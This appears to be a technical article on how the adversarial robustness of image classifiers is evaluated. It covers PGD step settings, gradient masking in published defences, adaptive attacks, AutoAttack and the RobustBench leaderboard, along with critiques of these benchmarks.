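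*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) recommends this way of counting. Averaging over the attacks would give 57% here, and adding more weak attacks would raise the average. Croce and colleagues mention that Carlini criticised an earlier benchmark, DEEPSEC, for reporting such averages.

### How 20 steps at 8/255 became the usual test

Later papers kept the PGD settings that Mądry and colleagues had used in their CIFAR-10 tests (20 steps of size 2 at ε = 8), so readers could compare new results with old ones. Zhang and colleagues' 56.6% accuracy for TRADES and Raghunathan and colleagues' 58.5% with extra images were both measured with 20 steps. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) calls PGD the most popular method for testing robustness, since it takes little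 compute and often works well.

Even ε varies slightly between papers. Some, including the one on TRADES, use 0.031 (about 7.9/255), and Croce and Hein list the networks evaluated at that value separately.

The choice of 20 steps does not come from the theory. Twenty-step PGD worked well on Mądry's own network, where the accuracy it measured was within about three points of the accuracy under the best later attacks. But a defence can also do well against 20-step PGD by making its gradients useless to an attacker.

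### Masked gradients in published defences

Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from ICLR 2018 that claimed white-box robustness without a proof. Seven relied on what they call obfuscated gradients, a kind of gradient masking that results from the design of the defence. The researchers broke six of these completely and one partly, within the limits that each paper had set for the attacker. They found three causes, and a way around each:

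- **Shattered gradients.** Part of the defence has no useful derivative. Thermometer encoding, for example, turns each pixel into a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, a pixel of 0.69 becomes six ones and four zeros. A tiny change leaves the row as it was, so the gradient is zero, although raising the pixel to 0.72 adds a seventh one. The attackers use the real encoding to compute the output, but replace it with a smooth ramp when they compute the gradient.
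- **Stochastic gradients.** The defence makes random choices, such as resizing the image by a random amount. If four draws give slopes of 5, −2, 3 and −2 for a pixel, half of them point the wrong way, but their average is 1. The attackers average the gradient over many draws.
- **Vanishing or exploding gradients.** The defence runs a long chain of computations, for instance by repeatedly adjusting the image with a generative model before classifying it. The attackers replace the chain with something simpler when they compute the gradient, or search only among images that the chain leaves unchanged.

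These methods brought several published scores close to zero:

| Defence | Dataset | Claimed accuracy | Accuracy under the new attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | CIFAR-10 | 50% | 0% |
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 80% | 30% |
| PixelDefend, a generative model that cleans the image | CIFAR-10 | 46% | 9% |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | 32.8% | 0% |
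| Rebuilding the image from clean patches, and similar changes | ImageNet | over 60% | 0% |

Mądry's PGD-trained network kept 47% accuracy at ε = 0.031, and Athalye and colleagues couldn't disprove any of the claims made for it. The other defence that held up was also a form of adversarial training, but it reached only 15% at ε = 0.015, where Mądry's network kept over 70%.

Adding thermometer encoding to adversarial training made the network less robust than adversarial training alone, probably because the network was trained on a weak attack designed for the encoding and so never learned to resist a strong one.

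Athalye and colleagues list five signs of masked gradients:

- One-step attacks do better than iterative ones.
- Black-box attacks do better than white-box ones.
- Attacks with no limit on the perturbation don't reach 100% success.
- Random sampling finds adversarial examples where gradient attacks find none.
- A larger ε doesn't make attacks more successful.

They warned that the list of signs of gradient masking might not catch every case. Even so, researchers began to treat a network that showed none of the signs as free of masking. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) argue against this, because the signs can reveal masking but their absence doesn't rule it out. Their main concern is defences that inject random noise into the network.

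### Guidelines for evaluation

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye, Goodfellow, Kurakin, Mądry and colleagues, 2019) recommends that a defence paper state the attacker's goals, knowledge and permitted changes precisely enough that others could disprove its claim. Anyone testing that claim has to stay within those limits, so breaking an L2 defence with an L∞ change is useful research but doesn't refute the paper's claim.

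The attacker should also know how the defence works. This follows Kerckhoffs' principle in cryptography, which allows a secret key but not a secret algorithm. A defence may keep secret a value that is easy to replace and impossible to extract. Random numbers drawn afresh for each image meet this standard, but a fixed random vector added to the network's output does not, because an attacker can find it by subtracting the expected output from the observed one.

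The most important rule is to use adaptive attacks, which are designed for the particular defence. Existing attacks with default settings aren't enough, since their inventors tuned them on older defences. Carlini and colleagues ask researchers who have just built a defence to try as hard as they can to break it.

Completing a checklist isn't enough to follow the rule. *Learning to Defend by Learning to Attack* (2018) answers the group's checklist item by item in an appendix. The items include reporting clean accuracy, not relying on FGSM, plotting attack success against ε, and trying attacks that don't use gradients. Under adaptive attacks, it lists PGD, Carlini and Wagner's attack, and an attack designed for the model, but only the last is clearly adaptive in the guidelines' sense. On masked gradients, the appendix states only that the method doesn't use them.

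Hardly any defence papers used adaptive attacks in 2017, about a third did in 2018, and nearly all did by 2020. To test how well this practice worked, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, chose 13 recent defences from leading conferences and pushed the accuracy of every one well below the published figure. For most, accuracy fell to that of an undefended baseline.

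Tramèr and colleagues used simpler attacks than those in the original papers. Some authors had reused an attack that broke an earlier defence without adapting it to their own. Others had maximised a loss that didn't reliably track the attack's success, so even an input that maximised it might not be an adversarial example. Tramèr and colleagues usually kept plain gradient steps and changed the loss, targeted the component the defence relied on most, or used a gradient-free attack where gradients were useless. No single method would have broken all 13 defences, and they conclude that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated".

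### Why PGD with fixed steps can fail

A month later, Croce and Hein published an automated test. They proposed it as a minimum that every new defence should pass, not as a replacement for adaptive attacks. They attributed the failures of ordinary PGD to its fixed step size and its use of cross-entropy.

A large fixed step jumps over maxima, while a small one moves the input only a short distance. Croce and Hein ran PGD for 1,000 steps with seven step sizes from ε/100 to 2ε, adding momentum, which carries part of each step into the next. With every step size, the loss soon levelled off below the highest value they could reach. The number of steps is therefore a poor measure of an attack's strength.

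Their replacement, Auto-PGD, starts with steps of 2ε, enough to cross the whole box at once, and checks its progress at set points. In a run of 100 steps, the checks come after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. The attack halves the step size if either of these is true:

- Fewer than 75% of the steps since the last check raised the loss.
- The step size stayed the same at the last check, and the highest loss found so far hasn't improved since then.

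After halving the step size, it returns to the best point found so far. On the earlier loss 2 + 2t − 10t², PGD with steps of 0.04 alternated between 0.08 and 0.12. Ignoring momentum, a halved step of 0.02 from either point reaches the maximum at 0.10.

Cross-entropy depends on the scale of the logits, although the predicted label doesn't. Suppose the true class has a logit of 10, the next two classes have 7 and 4, and the rest are far lower. The true class's probability is about 0.95, and the gradient is usable. If the network multiplies all its logits by 100, its predictions stay the same, but the probabilities of the wrong classes fall below 10⁻¹³⁰. In single precision these round to zero, so the gradient becomes exactly zero and the attack stops.

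Croce and Hein found that almost every entry of the cross-entropy gradient was zero in a published CIFAR-10 network, and 100-step PGD on that loss had little effect. Dividing the logits by a constant made the same attack work.

Their alternative is the difference of logits ratio (DLR):

DLR = −(z_y − highest wrong logit) / (highest logit − third-highest logit)

Here z_y is the true class's logit. In the example, DLR is −(10 − 7)/(10 − 4) = −0.5, and multiplying every logit by 100 does not change it. If an attack lowers the true class's logit to 6.9 and changes nothing else, DLR becomes 0.1/3 ≈ 0.03. DLR is positive only when the network is wrong. Carlini and Wagner's margin loss has the same sign but lacks the denominator, so extreme scaling can still disrupt it.

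Croce and Hein compared the versions on 43 networks trained for L∞ robustness. The table gives average accuracy, and its middle column uses the fixed-step version that most often did best:

| Loss | PGD with fixed steps | Auto-PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 54.84% | 54.00% |
| Carlini and Wagner's margin loss | 50.42% | 49.46% |
| DLR | 50.47% | 48.53% |

With a fixed step size, replacing cross-entropy with either margin loss lowers average accuracy by about 4.4 points. Choosing the step size automatically lowers it by one or two points. All these attacks give similar results on Mądry's network, so most of the gain from a new loss probably comes from a minority of networks on which cross-entropy fails badly.

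### AutoAttack

Better steps and a better loss still leave attacks that follow gradients. AutoAttack therefore combines two versions of Auto-PGD with two other methods, all with fixed settings:

- Auto-PGD on cross-entropy runs once, for 100 steps.
- Auto-PGD on a targeted form of DLR runs for 100 steps against each of the nine wrong classes with the highest scores.
- FAB looks for the smallest change that causes an error. It treats the boundary between the true class and a target class as locally flat and heads for a nearby point on it. At ε = 8/255 ≈ 0.031, a change of 0.028 counts as a success and one of 0.035 doesn't. It also tries nine target classes.
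- Square Attack makes random changes and keeps those that help. It uses 5,000 queries to the network and no gradients.

An image counts as correct only if all four attacks fail. To save time, the program runs each attack only on images for which all earlier attacks failed. An image that goes through all four attacks takes 1,900 gradient-based steps and 5,000 queries, compared with 20 steps for PGD-20.

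### What happened when published defences were re-tested

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 deterministic networks from recent papers and found lower accuracy than published for all but one. The gap was more than 10 points for 13 networks and more than 30 points for eight. For the exception, the two figures differed by 0.03 points, and the published evaluation had used 200 steps and 180 restarts, or 36,000 steps per image. Nine randomised defences also scored below their published figures, seven of them by more than 10 points.

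The table compares three familiar CIFAR-10 networks with defences by Wang and Zhang, Pang and colleagues, and Xiao and colleagues. All figures are accuracies in per cent.

| Network | Published | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, targeted DLR | FAB | Square | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues | 47.04 | 44.75 | 44.28 | 44.75 | 53.10 | 44.04 |
| Wong and colleagues | 46.06 | 45.90 | 43.22 | 43.74 | 53.32 | 43.21 |
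| Rice and colleagues | 58 | 57.00 | 53.43 | 53.83 | 61.37 | 53.42 |
| Wang and Zhang | 58.6 | 59.09 | 33.61 | 31.19 | 64.22 | 29.35 |
| Pang and colleagues | 31.4 | 89.48 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 35.82 | 0.00 |
| Xiao and colleagues | 52.4 | 39.99 | 32.34 | 79.28 | 20.44 | 18.50 |

PGD-trained networks hold up about as well as they did against Athalye and colleagues, losing three to five points. By their published figures, Wang and Zhang's network was more than 11 points better than Mądry's, but under AutoAttack it is nearly 15 points worse. With all the attacks combined, their network scores 1.84 points lower than under FAB, the best single attack, so on 184 of the 10,000 test images FAB failed and another attack succeeded.

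On Pang's network, Auto-PGD with cross-entropy barely lowers accuracy from its clean value of 93.52%, but with DLR it makes the network misclassify every image. On Xiao's network, FAB has no effect, while Square Attack causes most of the drop in accuracy. A test that used only one of the four attacks would have missed or seriously understated at least one of these failures.

One MNIST network allows a rare check on AutoAttack, because its robust accuracy has been proven to be at least 93.32%. AutoAttack's estimate is 93.96%, so it overstates robust accuracy by at most 0.64 points. The accuracy originally reported for the network was 96.38%, which is at least 2.4 points too high.

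### RobustBench

AutoAttack made a public ranking practical because every entry could be tested in the same way. Croce and colleagues launched RobustBench in 2020 and had published more than 120 evaluations by the following year. About half were for CIFAR-10 under L∞ attacks with ε = 8/255. The others covered CIFAR-100, ImageNet, L2 attacks, and common image corruptions such as blur.

The ranking accepts only classifiers that:

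- generally have non-zero gradients with respect to the input
- give the same output every time for the same image
- don't run an optimisation procedure while classifying

These rules exclude designs that mainly make attacks harder to run, including most of those that Athalye and colleagues broke. They also exclude any such design that works. Croce and colleagues promise to relax the rules once a reliable standard test exists. Entrants must have a public paper and share their weights with the organisers, who run AutoAttack themselves. An entry without weights can appear temporarily, marked as unverified.

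A separate column gives the lowest accuracy anyone has found, including with adaptive attacks. The software also prints a warning when Square Attack lowers accuracy by more than 0.2 points after the gradient-based attacks have finished, because such a drop is a sign of masked gradients.

Xiao's network shows why the warning is useful. Each layer keeps only its largest values and sets the others to zero, so a tiny change in the image can alter which values it keeps and change the output sharply. Tramèr and colleagues broke this design too. When Croce and colleagues ran Square Attack from 30 random starts instead of one, accuracy fell to 7.40%, compared with 18.50% under AutoAttack. At the time, the network was the only entry in the ranking with the warning.

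In 2021 the highest CIFAR-10 scores were 66.56% for a network trained with extra images and 64.58% for one trained without them. Wu and colleagues' vision transformer reached 74.97% in 2025, about 15 points short of the predicted plateau near 90%. On ImageNet with ε = 4/255, the one L∞ network in Croce and Hein's main comparison scored 27.6% in 2020. In 2024 the billion-parameter transformer described earlier raised the ImageNet record by more than 11 points.

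These averages hide large differences between classes. Croce and colleagues found that robust accuracy was especially low for deer, although more robust networks generally had smaller gaps between classes.

### Is the attack realistic?

Lorenz, Straßel and colleagues object in *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2022) that AutoAttack at 8/255 changes images so much that a simple program can detect the changes. Their detector measures the strength of different spatial frequencies in an image and passes the results to a standard classifier. They report the share of all images on which the attack both fools the network and escapes detection. On CIFAR-10, one version of the detector caught every AutoAttack image but missed 43% of those from Carlini and Wagner's attack and 53% of those from DeepFool, another attack that looks for small changes.

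The same detector caught every image from plain PGD, BIM and FGSM, so the result isn't specific to AutoAttack. Those methods use most or all of the allowed ε. Carlini and Wagner's attack and DeepFool look for the smallest change that works, and a tiny change was enough here because the network had no adversarial training. On a robust network, these two attacks would need larger changes, which might be easier to detect. But Lorenz and colleagues repeated AutoAttack with smaller values of ε and still found it easier to detect than the other two.

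The detector's weaknesses matter more. If the test contained equal numbers of clean and attacked images, its published scores imply that it flagged about 8% of the clean ones, a serious drawback in a system where nearly all images are clean. None of the attacks was designed to evade the detector, either. Under the 2019 guidelines the detector is part of the defence, so an attacker would know about it and look for images that fool both the detector and the classifier.

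Their point about resolution is harder to answer. The detector missed 11% of AutoAttack's images on a version of ImageNet reduced to 32 × 32 pixels, but only 4% at 64 × 64. Results on CIFAR-10, which about three quarters of RobustBench's early evaluations used, may therefore be a poor guide to larger photographs.

Carlini and colleagues concede that small L∞ changes don't match real threats well, but defend them as a minimum test, since a network that fails against small changes will almost certainly fail against an attacker with more freedom. Croce and colleagues likewise say that a high place in the ranking doesn't make a network safe to use.

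### Tuning to a fixed test

Researchers have an incentive to optimise for any fixed test, and Croce and colleagues already see this happening with attacks. Many papers test new attacks only on Mądry's network and the TRADES network. On Mądry's CIFAR-10 network, the best two attacks in their ranking differ by 0.03 points, a gain that an attack could get by fitting the quirks of one network.

Teams developing defences face the same temptation. If a team trains 20 variants and publishes the one with the best AutoAttack score on the test set, part of that variant's lead is luck. The standard error of a 70% score on 10,000 images is about 0.46 points, so a difference of a few tenths of a point is weak evidence that one method is better. For ImageNet, Croce and Hein used 1,000 images, which raises the error to about 1.4 points at their network's accuracy.

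A more serious risk is that a design resists all four attacks without being robust. The admission rules and the warning reduce this risk, and there is little sign of it in ordinary adversarially trained networks, since MultiTargeted lowered the accuracy of the top 2021 entry by only 0.02 points. For an unusual design, AutoAttack can overestimate robust accuracy by 11 points, as it did for Xiao's network, and only an adaptive attack will reveal the error.

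### Where plain PGD remains in use

PGD is still the standard attack inside the training loop, where AutoAttack would be far too slow. Researchers also use PGD to choose between saved versions of a network and to compare settings during development. PGD with 40 steps and a margin loss typically gives an accuracy about one percentage point above AutoAttack's, which is close enough for choosing between settings that differ by several points.

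The gap varies by network, though. Croce and Hein also ran Auto-PGD on the untargeted DLR loss, using 100 steps and five restarts. The accuracy it measured was 1.1 points above AutoAttack's for the most robust CIFAR-10 network in their comparison, 2.0 points above for Mądry's, and 8.8 points above for one other network.

Zhao and colleagues still reported PGD with 10, 20 and 50 steps in 2026, alongside AutoAttack. Their results on CIFAR-10, with three rival training methods, show how much the choice of test can matter:

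| Training method | PGD, 20 steps | Auto-PGD | Carlini and Wagner's attack | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | 59.57% | 59.48% | 49.86% | 48.08% |
| FGSM-PGK | 55.58% | 55.44% | 50.90% | 48.94% |
| LAS-AWP | 55.57% | 54.18% | 51.53% | 49.46% |
| FGSM-PGI | 54.54% | 54.62% | 50.88% | 48.60% |

Their method leads by four points under PGD-20 but ranks last of the four methods under AutoAttack. Auto-PGD alone gives nearly the same figure as PGD-20, so step size isn't the reason. Carlini and Wagner's attack lowers accuracy by almost ten points. Zhao and colleagues explain that PGD pushes an image towards all wrong classes at once, while Carlini and Wagner's attack pushes it towards whichever is easiest to reach.

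Another of their experiments supports this. When the network misclassifies an attacked training image, their method lowers the target probability of the most likely wrong class. Increasing this adjustment from zero to 1.2 times its normal size raised accuracy under ten-step PGD from 58.77% to 60.72%, but lowered it under Carlini and Wagner's attack from 51.02% to 49.89%. The adjustment may make the nearest wrong class less probable, and so reduce its weight in the cross-entropy gradient, without moving the boundary further away. Anyone who tuned the method on PGD alone would have chosen the setting that is worse against the stronger attack. Comparing one-step attacks with iterative ones does not reveal the problem, since the one-step attacks are weaker, as they should be.

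### Recording the whole attack

Final accuracy doesn't show how an attack reached its result. In August 2026, Durgule recorded the loss, the gradient and the predicted label at every step of 20-step PGD to see whether the attack's path indicates how robust a network is. The small study used one dataset (Fashion-MNIST), one architecture with two convolutional layers, and 3,000 correctly classified images for each of three networks. One network had ordinary training, and the other two had adversarial training, one with ε = 0.1 and the other with ε = 0.2.

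The two robust networks had similar loss curves, with average final losses of 0.388 and 0.440. Yet their accuracies under attacks with ε = 0.2 were 8.35% and 68.24%. Durgule concludes that loss curves are a poor indicator of robustness.

However, the comparison mixes two values of ε. The loss curves come from attacks with ε = 0.1, where the networks' accuracies are 72.98% and 75.26%. Networks this close in robustness should have similar losses. The experiment doesn't show that loss curves recorded at ε = 0.2 would fail to distinguish the two networks.

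Durgule found that the step at which the label first changes was a better guide. The ordinary network usually failed at the first step, while many images survived all 20 steps on the network trained with ε = 0.2. This measure partly repeats the accuracy figure, because the images whose label never changes are the ones that survive that run of PGD. It also records when the failures occur, which can distinguish a network that fails at once from one that fails near the end.

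At the start of the attack, the average cosine similarity between successive gradients was 0.758 for the network trained with ε = 0.1 and only 0.198 for the one trained with ε = 0.2. Stable gradients are therefore not a sign of greater robustness here. But erratic gradients can also make PGD less effective, and Durgule left AutoAttack for future work, so the 68.24% may overstate the network's true robust accuracy by more than the other figures do.
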